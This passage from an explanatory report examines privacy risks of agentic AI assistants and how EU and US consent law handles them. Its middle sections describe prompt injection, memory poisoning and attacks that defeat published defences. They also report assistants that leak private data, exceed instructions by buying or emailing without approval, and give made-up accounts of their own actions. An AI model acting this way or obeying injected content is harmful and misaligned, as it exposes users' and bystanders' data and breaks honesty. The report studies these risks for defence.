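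Ancell attributes the leak to several agents sharing one cloud computer, while InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a second-hand account in Ukrainian, attributes it to a mix-up over chat names. Both could be right, since the shared computer would explain how an agent that posts to Slack got bank data, and the mix-up would explain why it posted the data to the whole company.

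Grok Bot's design makes the first explanation plausible. Its maker, SpaceXAI, describes staff running many bots at once, with separate bots for jobs such as expenses and email and another to manage them. According to Copes's *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, the bots work through a personal cloud computer that holds files, applications and open browser sessions. If the bots all use the same computer, giving them separate jobs does little to separate the data.

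An assistant can also expose data because it reads more than it needs. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its settings file, so it read all of the computer's stored variables and exposed live passwords. It repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. The assistant admitted the leak, but such an admission is weak evidence of what happened, because an assistant can make up an account of its own actions, as Muse did about how it read Aten's messages.

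### How often assistants share too much

Several benchmarks test whether language models can judge who should know what. Most build on Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on context.

Mireshghallah (2025), in *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, describes ConfAIde, a benchmark she helped create. In one of its tests, a model reads about a meeting where some people know a secret and others don't, then writes a to-do list for everyone. A typical failure is to remind Alice to attend her own surprise party. GPT-3.5 revealed secrets 95% of the time and GPT-4 22%. In about half of the failures, the model acknowledged that the information was private and revealed it anyway. In another 38% of failures, it lost track of who knew what.

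ChatGPT made a similar mistake during a live OpenAI demonstration in December 2024. It wrote an email to everyone in a Secret Santa exchange that listed who was giving what to whom and also reminded them to keep their gifts a surprise.

An assistant may leak sensitive information even when it can recognize that sharing it is inappropriate. In *PrivacyLens* (2024), Shao, Li and colleagues gave models a record of what an assistant had read in someone's messages and calendar, and asked for the final step, such as an email. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26% of cases and Llama 3, an open model from Meta, in 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models did better when asked whether a disclosure was appropriate.

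Errors also add up over time. Mireshghallah reports that leakage rose from nothing to 20% over 50 queries to a model with a memory. *CIMemories*, the 2025 paper from that project, gave models more than 100 personal details about each of several invented users, and tasks that called for only some of those details. The share of details that GPT-5 had improperly revealed rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. If every task had carried the same 0.1% risk, the share would have reached only about 3.9%, so some tasks must have been much riskier than others. A model can score well on privacy by revealing almost nothing, and in these tests the models that revealed less were often worse at the tasks.

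Companies have since replaced all of these models, and the fall from 95% to 22% shows that a newer model can do much better. Mireshghallah argues that larger models alone won't solve the problem, because by late 2025 scores on ConfAIde had barely moved while scores in coding and mathematics had risen quickly. In the summer of 2026, Jarin and colleagues deliberately got Gemini to leak data into emails, which suggests that the problem had not gone away.

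### Instructions hidden in what an assistant reads

*Prompt injection* means hiding hostile instructions in content that an assistant reads, such as an email, a web page, a shared document or a calendar invitation. The assistant may follow these instructions as if they came from its user.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives everything as one stream of text. The user's request, the company's rules and the email to summarise all arrive in the same form, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions. It usually gets this right, but its design doesn't guarantee this. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they can fix a similar flaw in databases, where software can keep commands and data strictly apart.

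The programmer Simon Willison argued in June 2025 that an assistant becomes dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send information out. He called this the "lethal trifecta". Take away any one of the three and this kind of theft fails:

| What the assistant lacks | Why a thief can't steal data this way |
|---|---|
| Private data | The assistant has nothing worth taking |
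| Content from strangers | The thief can't get instructions to it |
| A way to send data out | The data has no route to the thief |

An inbox meets two of the three conditions, because it holds private messages and anyone can add to it. The third, a way to send information out, is hard to rule out. An assistant that can't send email may still be able to fill in a booking form or open a web page, and both pass some information to another computer. The woman with the bad knee wants her assistant to find a referral in her inbox and book a clinic online, which requires all three.

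In June 2025 the security company Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers. A single email could cause Copilot to leak data from its user's files and messages, even if the user didn't click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

Alex Cohen, co-founder of a health technology company and an early tester of the invitation-only personal assistant Instinct, noticed the same weakness. He reported no theft, but he deleted his account after seeing how easily emails could steer the assistant, according to Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox*.

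### Poisoned memories

An ordinary prompt injection usually stops affecting the assistant when the task ends. *Memory poisoning* lasts longer, because the hostile content leads the assistant to save a false fact or an instruction in its memory. If the woman with the bad knee has 20 chats a month, a hostile web page might affect one of them, but a memory saved from that page could affect all 20, every month, until somebody deletes it. By then she may not know which page it came from.

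She may also fail to find it, because an assistant's settings may not show everything it has stored, as Jarin and colleagues found.

In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger planted a memory in ChatGPT's Mac app that caused it to send him everything the user typed in later conversations. OpenAI closed that route for sending data out. Rehberger tested the attack only on himself, but companies have since tried a milder version on the public. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies, many of them behind website buttons that offered an AI summary. The prompts were designed to make the reader's assistant remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, so the number that worked is unknown.

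In laboratory tests, MINJA, a memory-poisoning attack published in 2025, planted false records more than 95% of the time in agents whose users shared one memory. A follow-up study, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), found the attack much less effective when the memory already held many genuine records, as a regular user's would. Most personal assistants also keep each user's memory separate, so the 95% rate is a poor guide to how often the attack would succeed against them.

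Attackers can corrupt an assistant's memory by poisoning it, but they can also try to read it. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a survey of 180 sources, describes one benchmark that extracts private interactions from an agent's memory by asking the agent questions. In another, secrets from earlier sessions leak into the agent's requests to outside services, and a user would rarely see those requests.

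### How well the defences work

Companies train their models to ignore hostile instructions and add filters to detect them. Published success rates for attacks on these defences range from about 1% to over 90%, mostly because some tests were much easier for attackers than others.

In August 2025, Anthropic ran 123 test cases on its browser agent, Claude for Chrome. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the company's protections and 11.2% of the time with them. That November, Anthropic reported that an attacker that could adapt its attempts succeeded about 1% of the time against a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with better protections. The company said that 1% was still a meaningful risk.

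Outside attackers fail on most attempts but eventually succeed. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Zou and colleagues ran a public competition to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of them, about 3%, succeeded. When the researchers turned the successful attacks into a benchmark, nearly all the agents tested broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 tries.

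*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most were originally reported to let almost no attacks through. Attacks designed for each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Few criminals have the researchers' skill or patience, but the results show that a defence can look excellent only because nobody has tried hard to beat it.

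Even a very good defence will fail many times if thieves send enough hostile emails. If an assistant resists 99% of them, a user who receives one a year has a 1% chance of losing data that year, which she might accept. But a thief who sends one email to each of a million users can expect to succeed with 10,000 of them. If someone sends 100 different emails to the same person, and each has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

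All these tests took place before Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched dots. Newer assistants may resist attacks better, but they have access to more accounts and run for longer without supervision.

### Stolen logins and connectors

A thief who has a user's password can log in to an assistant instead of tricking it. Criminals already trade passwords that malicious software has copied from people's browsers. In 2023 the security company Group-IB found that saved ChatGPT logins from 101,134 infected devices had been put on sale over one year. At the time, such a login mainly gave a thief the user's chat history. A login to an agentic assistant could also let the thief search the user's email and use their other accounts.

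Connecting an assistant to an email account gives thieves something else to steal. The assistant usually receives a *token*, a digital key that lets it into the account without the user's password. A thief who copies the token may not need the password or the code on the user's phone, and his searches can look just like the assistant's.

In August 2025 thieves stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, and used them to copy customer records from Salesforce, a sales database. Google's security researchers said the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations, all of which had connected Drift to their systems. The thieves also read email in a small number of Google accounts connected to Drift, and searched the stolen data for passwords.

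People who run an agent themselves don't depend on one provider's security, but they have to manage their own. One such agent, OpenClaw, runs on the user's computer or a rented server. By the end of January 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys could see more than 21,000 OpenClaw agents from the open internet, though many required a key to get in. In February, the security company Hudson Rock reported that malicious software had copied the configuration files of one person's OpenClaw agent, including its access key.

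Agents can also weaken checks meant to stop thieves. Websites often email a one-time code to confirm who is logging in. Anita Kirkovska, another Instinct tester, found that Instinct had taken a sign-up code from her email to finish a restaurant booking. That was convenient, but anyone who gained control of the assistant could use codes in her inbox the same way.

Many people voluntarily give AI agents their passwords. In October 2026 major US banks detected outside AI agents in customers' accounts, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026). Customers had generally given the agents access and their login details, though some agents seemed to go beyond their instructions (EconoTimes, *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions*, 2026). If a bank can't tell a customer's agent from a thief,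 it has to block some legitimate agents or let some thieves in.

Cheaper attacks make all of these weaknesses more serious. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that the National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The agency found that the attacks used familiar methods but were faster, more persistent and cheaper, and it thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. Its warning was about criminals who use AI as a tool, so it is evidence of the threat to passwords and servers in general and doesn't show how often personal assistants are attacked.

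### When the company exposes or keeps data

Providers sometimes leak data through ordinary software bugs. In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed payment details, but not full card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period.

Smaller providers can also expose data on a large scale. In early 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that Chat & Ask AI, a popular app that gives access to other companies' models, had misconfigured a database in a way that let a security researcher access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. It is unclear whether anyone with malicious intent found the messages first.

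Shared chats have leaked without any break-in. In July 2025 Fast Company found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations through Google. Their users had created a public link and ticked a box that made the chat discoverable, but many had probably misunderstood what the box did, because some of the chats were very personal. OpenAI soon removed the option. The next month Forbes found that search engines had listed more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok. Users had pressed a share button, which created a public page without warning them that search engines could list it.

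A company can also keep a user's data after she thinks she has taken it back. *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*, SC Media's summary of a TechCrunch report, describes Instinct, an agent with access to email, calendars, location, audio and screen contents. In August 2026, one tester, Claire Vo, disconnected her Google account and found that Instinct could still summarise her inbox. When she asked why, the agent replied that it had stored her emails in plain text so that it could search them later.

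The agent's explanation could be wrong, but it must have had a copy of her emails or some remaining access to keep summarising them. Another tester, Peter Yang, reported that Instinct would not delete his Gmail records when he asked, and that the company later added a setting for deleting them. Instinct told the Wall Street Journal that it was taking the security concerns seriously.

Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised on 26 August, treats disconnecting and deleting as separate steps. Users can revoke Instinct's access to Google at any time, and can ask Instinct to delete what it has collected or delete their whole account. The company promises not to train AI models on data from Google's work services, such as Gmail and Calendar. It may train on other data unless the user opts out, and opting out doesn't undo earlier training.

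Lin and colleagues point out that a company hasn't necessarily deleted a fact just because its assistant doesn't mention it. Vo discovered that her emails were still stored because Instinct kept using them. If it had stored them without using them, she would probably never have known.

### What has happened and what researchers have only shown

Known incidents and laboratory attacks don't match up neatly.

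| Route | Has happened to users | Shown by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own error | Bank details in Slack, Robb's home address sent to a buyer | Leaks in ConfAIde, PrivacyLens and CIMemories |
| Hostile content | Companies' attempts to plant memories | EchoLeak, Rehberger's planted memory, the public competition |
| Stolen access | Drift's tokens, ChatGPT logins on criminal markets | OpenClaw agents visible from the internet |
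| Provider failure | Searchable chats, the 2023 ChatGPT bug, Instinct's copies | The Chat & Ask AI database |

Prompt injection is by far the most studied risk, but there is little public evidence that thieves have used it to steal an ordinary person's email. The closest cases involve programmers. In February 2026 someone published a tampered version of Cline, a coding assistant, that installed OpenClaw on users' computers. People downloaded it about 4,000 times before the company withdrew it. Days earlier, the researcher Adnan Khan had shown that a malicious message to the AI agent that sorted Cline's bug reports could expose the keys used to publish new versions.

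Few thefts have been reported, perhaps because criminals still find stolen passwords easier than prompt injection. That would fit the National Cyber Security Centre's view that most attacks use familiar methods. Prompt injection may also be going unnoticed, since a victim sees nothing unusual when an assistant passes on a document. Both explanations are probably partly true, but the reported cases don't show how much each contributes.

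Public reports of incidents can't show how common the other failures are either. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, with a summary written by AI. Such a monitor includes only incidents that get noticed, and an incident is far more likely to be noticed if it happens to someone with an audience. Mac runs a company, and Instinct's testers included investors and founders with many followers. If one in 10,000 of Muse's 10 million account holders had a private message go astray each year, there would be 1,000 incidents. Newspapers might report five of them, but they might also report five if there had been only ten incidents.

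To measure how often its assistant sends something private to the wrong person, a company would have to check a random sample of what the assistant sends and publish the result. It would need users' permission, because the check would involve reading private messages. Benchmarks can't replace this check, because researchers choose situations in which a leak is possible. Lin and colleagues found that the direct evidence on protecting agents' memories came from controlled tests, not from products in everyday use.

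### What approval prompts and isolation reduce

An approval prompt lets the user stop a bad message before the assistant sends it. It works best against the assistant's own errors, because the user can see that the recipient is wrong or that her diagnosis doesn't belong in the email. It can also stop some prompt injections. It doesn't protect against a break-in at the provider or a thief with a stolen token, because neither triggers the prompt.

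Requiring users to approve an assistant's messages prevents leaks only if they read the drafts. Suppose an assistant drafts 1,000 messages a year and five contain private information that they shouldn't. A user who reads every draft and catches 90% of these mistakes misses one every two years, while a user who only glances at the drafts and catches 20% misses four a year. Since 995 of the 1,000 drafts are fine, users have little reason to keep reading closely.

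An approval prompt also protects the user only if it appears. Katie Jacobs Stanton, an investor who tested Instinct, disconnected her email after the agent sent a harmless message without checking with her. InternetUA reports that Annika Benning wanted only suggestions for replacing a swimsuit she had returned, but the agent skipped the usual confirmation and bought one with her refund. Copes explains that Grok Bot has approval rules for actions that need a person's consent. Someone has to decide beforehand which actions those are, and might not consider posting to a company's own Slack risky enough to include.

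Isolation limits how much one failure can expose. If Mac's finance bot had used a different computer from the bot that posted to Slack, the second bot might never have had access to his balances. A connector that can read a calendar but not email gives a thief less to steal. Muse's virtual machines isolate users from one another, but they don't isolate a user's bank account from her inbox.

Developers can also separate what an assistant reads from what it does. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which one model plans the task from the user's request alone, while a second model reads emails and web pages but can't take any action. The system also tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks it from going anywhere it shouldn't. It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with a guarantee against certain attacks, compared with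 84% for an unprotected system. An attacker could still use an email to make a summary false, but couldn't choose where the assistant sent the user's files.

Isolation makes an assistant less convenient, because assistants are useful partly for combining information. Confidential computing, which hides data from the provider while a program runs, can keep Meta's staff out of a user's files, but it can't stop the user's assistant from emailing those files to the wrong person.

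The most complete form of isolation is not to connect an account at all. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert interviewed for CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, would love help with his email and bills. But he doesn't trust any agent on the market with his email, bank details or health records, because someone could exploit the agent or it could go beyond its instructions. His choice protects his own accounts, but not the emails he sends to friends who have connected theirs.

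## What consent can and cannot control

Where privacy law relies on decisions like Kovetz's, it can protect people only from risks that a yes or a no can change.

### What counts as consent in the EU

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data, and consent is one of six. If the woman with the bad knee asks an assistant to book a specialist, the company can probably read her calendar without separate consent, because it needs to do so to fulfil its contract with her. A contract isn't enough for health data, which the company usually needs her *explicit consent* to use, meaning a clear statement that she agrees.

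Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the user must be able to withdraw it. A company can meet these conditions fairly easily for a single booking, but it is harder for an assistant that decides what to store and do after the user has consented.

Consent is freely given only if she can refuse without being penalized. If she won't connect her inbox, the assistant can't search it for her referral, but that isn't a penalty because the search requires access. It would be a penalty if the assistant wouldn't book anything until she let the company use her chats for advertising. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people who refuse data uses the service doesn't need must still be able to use the service, though the company may, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for a version without those uses.

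Specific consent is consent to a particular purpose, such as "find my referral", rather than one like "help with everyday life", which could cover almost anything. *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report by the ICO, the UK's privacy regulator, warns that organisations could set purposes so broadly that they cover everything an agent might do.

To give informed consent, a user has to know who will use her data and what for. When she signs up, a company can tell her that the assistant will remember whatever it judges useful, but not that it will store a scan result in March, because nobody knows that yet. An assistant that acts as an agent may also send her data to companies she has never heard of. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, says organisations must tell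 people about these extra recipients and about changes in how long they store data.

Unambiguous consent requires a clear action, and in 2019 the Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box doesn't count. A user who taps "connect" shows that she wants to connect Gmail, but this is weak evidence that she wants the assistant to keep a diagnosis it finds there. The AEPD warns that an agent might also give consent or enter into a contract for its user by mistake, because of an attack, or in exchange for access to a service such as a news site. If her assistant accepts a clinic's marketing emails to finish a booking, the clinic has a record of her consent even though she never saw the request.

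Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful, but the company normally has to erase the data unless it has another legal basis for keeping it. If the assistant has already copied a user's diagnosis into a summary and an email to her manager, the company has to find the summary and can't recall the email. The ICO expects agents' complex data flows to make such removal harder.

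According to the same report, companies probably can't easily get explicit consent for sensitive data unless people have a genuine choice, for instance because the agent works properly without that data and only becomes more personal with it. Claude's setting for sensitive topics, which is off until the user turns it on, comes close to this. But the EU's rules on sensitive data cover much more than what people knowingly share. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that they also cover data that reveals something sensitive indirectly. That case concerned a Lithuanian law under which an official website could publish the name of someone's partner and so disclose their sexual orientation. In the Facebook case the court added that a single sensitive item brings a whole batch of data under the stricter rules if the company collects the batch together and can't separate it, and most inboxes probably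 contain at least one such item.

### The American mix of notice, opt-outs and promises

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Companies post a privacy policy, and people who keep using the product usually count as having agreed. The FTC can sue a company for deception if it misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The agency alleged that Amazon had done this about deleting Alexa recordings.

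This gives companies a reason to promise little. A company that says it may keep chats indefinitely breaks no promise by doing so. The FTC can also act against *unfair* practices even when a company has disclosed them, but it must show that they cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an accusation. The inquiry could show whether the companies kept their promises about data, but it wouldn't by itself limit what they may write into their policies.

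About 20 states have broader privacy laws. California's law lets residents opt out of the sale of their data and limit how companies use sensitive information. It treats inferences about a person as personal information, and since 2025 it has stated that an AI system can contain personal information. It also restricts companies to data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate for their purpose, even if the customer has agreed to more. Regulations that took effect in January 2026 require many businesses to assess the risks before they sell personal data or process sensitive data, and set a January 2027 deadline for new rights over automated decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Those rights would do little for someone whose assistant only reads email and books appointments.

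A company must get a parent's verifiable permission before it knowingly collects personal data online from a child under 13. Amendments that the FTC adopted in 2025 added voiceprints to the data covered, required separate permission for most sharing with other companies, and barred companies from keeping children's data indefinitely, even with a parent's permission. A parent also can't give permission for a friend's child who visits and talks to the speaker.

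### What critics of consent argue

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that the average American would need about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, to read once the privacy policy of every website they visited. The median policy on popular sites had 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the average person visited an estimated 1,462 different sites a year (1,462 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 244).

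The estimate is old, and it applies less directly to assistants than people sometimes suggest. Someone who connects ten services to one assistant has eleven policies to read, which would take under two hours at the same speed. But the assistant can choose new services for her. If it used five new websites a week, she would need another 43 hours a year to read their policies. Even then, she wouldn't know what the assistant would infer or remember.

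Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that more reading time would not solve the problem. He used the term *privacy self-management* for the idea that the law should give people notice, access and choice and leave them to weigh the costs and benefits. People are often uninformed and make skewed decisions, but he thought even a well-informed, rational person would struggle. There are too many companies to manage one by one, harm often comes from data being combined years later, and some costs of lost privacy fall on society. The dilemma is that stricter rules could protect people from bad choices but would also stop them from making choices they want.

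In *Murky Consent* (2024) he proposed a way around this. He argues that most consent to data use is partly a fiction, whether people give it by staying silent, as in America, or by clicking, as in Europe. In his view, the law should accept this consent rather than try to turn it into full consent, but should give companies only a weak licence to use the data. A company would still have to avoid unreasonable risks, act loyally towards people and not thwart their reasonable expectations.

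Under such a rule, the woman's click could let an assistant remember her bad knee and suggest flat walking routes. It probably couldn't let the company sell the diagnosis to an insurer, even if the terms she accepted allowed this. The main weakness is that "loyal" and "reasonable" are vague, so companies and users might wait years for courts to decide what the licence permits. Some people would also be unable to make deals they understood and wanted.

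In Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Consent is only one condition those norms may impose. Others include confidentiality, need and legal duty. So a doctor may be able to share a scan with a surgeon without the patient's consent, but sharing it with her employer might be wrong even if she agreed.

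To judge a new technology, Nissenbaum first asks whether it changes who receives information, what kind they receive or on what terms. If someone's sister emailed them in confidence about her knee operation, an assistant that reads the email adds a recipient she didn't expect. Nissenbaum treats such a change as a warning, then asks whether the new practice serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old one. This test lets norms change when technology improves on them.

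Her approach is hard to apply where people haven't yet formed norms. Tran's participants found it no more acceptable for a hospital to receive their ChatGPT conversations than for an insurer to do so, so a lawmaker looking for settled expectations about chatbots might not find many. Still, the theory explains why the sister has a complaint even though nobody broke a promise to her, which consent-based rules can't easily do.

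### Sorting the risks

A person's consent can control a risk if the risk falls mainly on her, she can foresee it, and her decision changes what happens. The table applies these tests to the main risks of an assistant.

| Risk | Falls mainly on the user? | Can she foresee it? | Does her answer change it? | What consent can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An optional use, such as staff listening to her recordings | Yes | Yes, if the company explains it | Yes | Address it |
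| Open-ended purposes | Yes | No | Partly | Address it badly |
| Inferences about her | Yes | Rarely | Partly | Address it badly |
| Deletion that fails | Yes | Rarely | Only for future data | Address it badly |
| Exposure of bystanders | No | Partly | Only if every user refuses | Not address it |
| Theft | Partly | Only in general | Only by limiting what a thief can take | Not address it |
| Effects of concentration on others | No | Rarely | Hardly at all | Not address it |

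Consent works well for human review of voice recordings. A company can explain the review in a sentence, the assistant works without it, and someone who says no can expect that nobody will listen to their recordings. Consent works similarly for voice recognition and training on chats, as long as the company offers a separate choice about each. These choices still affect other people a little, because a recording can include a guest and a chat can describe a friend.

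Consent works badly for open-ended purposes because people decide before the important facts exist. A user can refuse to let an assistant remember anything, which gives her some control, but doesn't let her have it remember her diet and forget her diagnosis. Asking her about each new use would allow more specific choices, but would constantly interrupt her.

Inferences are even harder to control, because they can come from facts she considered harmless, such as her Tuesday appointments. A company could ask her permission to infer things about her health, and refusing would help if the software then made no such inferences. But she would seldom know if it made them anyway.

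Deletion matters to consent because people accept some risks expecting that they can change their minds. If a company keeps a copy of a user's data after she withdraws consent, her consent has become permanent without her agreeing to that. Withdrawing still stops the company from collecting new data, so consent gives her partial control.

People can limit what a thief could take by refusing to connect accounts, such as a bank account, to an assistant. But theft is still among the risks that consent can't address, because someone who agrees to let a company hold her data hasn't agreed to let a thief have it. Once she has connected an account, nothing she agrees to makes a break-in less likely, and she can't inspect the company's security beforehand.

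One person's choice makes little difference to data concentration. If a company has data on a hundred million people and one of them leaves, it can still draw nearly the same conclusions about everyone, including the person who left, because other people's data also reveals information about that person (a data externality). The data also remains just as attractive to thieves and investigators. Millions of people could change this by refusing together, but each decides separately, on a consent screen that doesn't show what the others chose.

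### The legal position of bystanders

A bystander has made no choice. Suppose the sister emails 20 relatives about her operation, and each has a 10% chance of using an assistant that reads their mail. The chance that at least one assistant reads her email is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Preventing this through consent would require every user to get permission from everyone who had ever written to them.

The GDPR doesn't require that of users, because its *household exemption* covers people who handle personal data for purely personal or household reasons, such as writing private letters or keeping an address book. Without the exemption, someone who noted a neighbour's birthday in a diary could need a legal basis. A woman who searches her own inbox for her sister's advice on knee surgery is almost certainly exempt, and using software to search probably doesn't change that.

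The exemption has limits, and an agent can cross them without its user noticing. In 2003 the Court of Justice refused to apply it to a church volunteer in Sweden who had written about her colleagues, including one's foot injury, on a public website. In 2014 the court refused to apply it to a home security camera that also filmed the street. A user may have to comply with the GDPR herself if her agent posts the sister's news on a public page, or if she gives it her clients' emails as well as her family's.

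The exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the assistant, because the GDPR still applies to organisations that provide the means for household activities. The sister therefore has rights against the company even though she never signed up. She can ask what it holds about her, object to some uses and request deletion. Information about her operation is also health data. If the company stores it for its own purposes, it would normally need her explicit consent or one of a few narrow exceptions, and an email to a relative doesn't obviously fit any of them.

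These rights are hard to use. The sister may never learn that an assistant read her email. The ICO calls this "invisible processing". The GDPR generally requires a company that gets a person's data from someone else to tell that person, unless this would take disproportionate effort. If she asks for her data, the company might have to search other people's accounts, and giving her what it found could expose their private messages. Her position may be weaker in California, where the right to delete covers only data that a business collected from the person making the request.

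### Is the law at fault, or its enforcement?

Supporters of European law can reply that much of this criticism doesn't apply to the EU. Consent there is only one legal basis for processing personal data, and it doesn't release a company from its other duties. The company must still limit what it uses data for, collect no more than it needs, delete data it no longer needs and keep the rest secure. If a use is likely to be high-risk, the company must assess the dangers beforehand, including dangers to people who aren't its customers.

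| Problem that consent leaves | EU duty that applies anyway | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended purposes | Specify each purpose | A purpose can be both honest and very broad |
| Excessive access | Use only necessary data | An assistant for everything can use almost anything |
| Failed deletion | Erase data on a valid request | Users often can't check |
| Exposure of bystanders | Inform them and respect their rights | They may not know which company to ask |
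| Theft | Take appropriate security measures | Some attacks succeed anyway |
| Concentration | Assess high risks to everyone affected | The GDPR sets no limit on how much one company may hold |

Regulators have started to explain what these duties mean for agents. The ICO says organisations should not give an agent access to data just because it might be useful one day. It also thinks members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to govern an agent, so suppliers must make sure their systems are suitable before selling them. The AEPD recommends separating memories by purpose, strictly limiting how long an agent keeps them, and letting people give or withdraw consent by type of data, use and recipient. A company that did all this would leave its users with far fewer decisions.

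If companies ignore such duties, the fault may lie with enforcement. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian campaign group noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram were forcing people to accept targeted advertising. Ireland's regulator fined their owner, Meta, €390 million in January 2023, partly because it had no valid legal basis for the advertising. The law covered the practice, but enforcing it took more than four and a half years. An AI product could easily change beyond recognition during a case that long, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT before the regulator announced its decision in this one.

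There is some evidence that the law also works even when no one is fined. When Meta announced that it would use conversations with its chatbot to choose advertisements, it left out the EU, at least at first. EU law is an obvious reason, though Meta may have had others.

Better enforcement would probably help most with the risks that consent handles poorly. A regulator can inspect a company's servers to check whether deletion works, which no user can do. Enforcement could also improve security and make companies respond to bystanders.

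But enforcement can't impose a limit that the rules don't contain. Data minimisation limits a company to the data it needs for its purpose. If the purpose is to help someone with her whole life, her old emails, bank statements and friends' messages may all be relevant. The ICO reports that some of the people it consulted in the industry wanted users to choose an agent's access in advance or widen it gradually, while others preferred broad access from the start because context makes agents work better. Regulators could reject such a broad purpose, but they would then be deciding which kinds of assistant people may have.

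The regulators' advice also leaves a gap for consumer assistants. The AEPD expressly excludes the use of agents at home, and the ICO's report is not formal guidance, as Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* points out. EU law therefore seems to address concentration incompletely, and much of the rest seems under-enforced. The same defence is much weaker in the United States, where most people have no comparable set of duties to enforce.

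### Changes to EU law under negotiation

The EU may soon rely less on consent for AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. One new article would confirm that companies can develop and run AI systems on the basis of *legitimate interest*, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*. This legal basis doesn't require consent, but the AEPD explains that a company must have a clearly identified interest, the use of data must be necessary for it, and people's rights must not outweigh that interest.

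Member states explicitly opposed the article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but on 21 October they agreed a negotiating position that includes a version of it. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they also want to keep the current definition of personal data, which the Commission had hoped to narrow, and to allow some use of sensitive data in AI training with safeguards.

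How much the article would change is in dispute. noyb's *AI* argues that companies could assume their interests come first, even for data typed decades ago and for people who were never their customers. It says the safeguards in the text only repeat existing duties. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also criticises the plan, but notes that the existing legal basis and the right to object would remain. On noyb's reading, a company could train a model on the woman's old chats about her knee unless she objected. Her sister could object too, but only if she knew that the company had her email.

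The Omnibus would also change cookie banners, but the Commission and the member states disagree about how to reduce constant consent requests. The Commission wanted to let people set their preference once, for example in their browser, and require websites to respect it. The member states rejected this and would instead add to the list of purposes that need no consent, such as measuring a site's audience, and stop websites from asking again for four months after someone has answered, Rudl reports. The Commission's plan would have made refusal easier, while the member states' plan would reduce both the number of requests and people's chances to refuse.

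None of this is law yet. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package, according to noyb's *Ranking*. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament can then start negotiating the final text with the member states.

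## Protections that do not depend on the user's choice

If EU law comes to rely less on consent, people will depend more on protections that work regardless of what they click. Lawmakers can impose some of these, such as limits on how long a company keeps data, and engineers can build others into the assistant. Each covers only some of the risks. For example, a rule against selling the diagnosis of the woman with the bad knee would not stop a thief from copying it.

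### Banning a use of data

A ban on a particular use of data still lets a company hold the data. A law could, for example, forbid companies to choose advertisements based on what people tell an assistant. The woman wouldn't have to find a setting, and the ban could also cover what her sister wrote in emails to her. The 2023 court order against Amazon contains a narrow ban of this kind. It forbids the company to improve products with data that a customer has asked it to delete.

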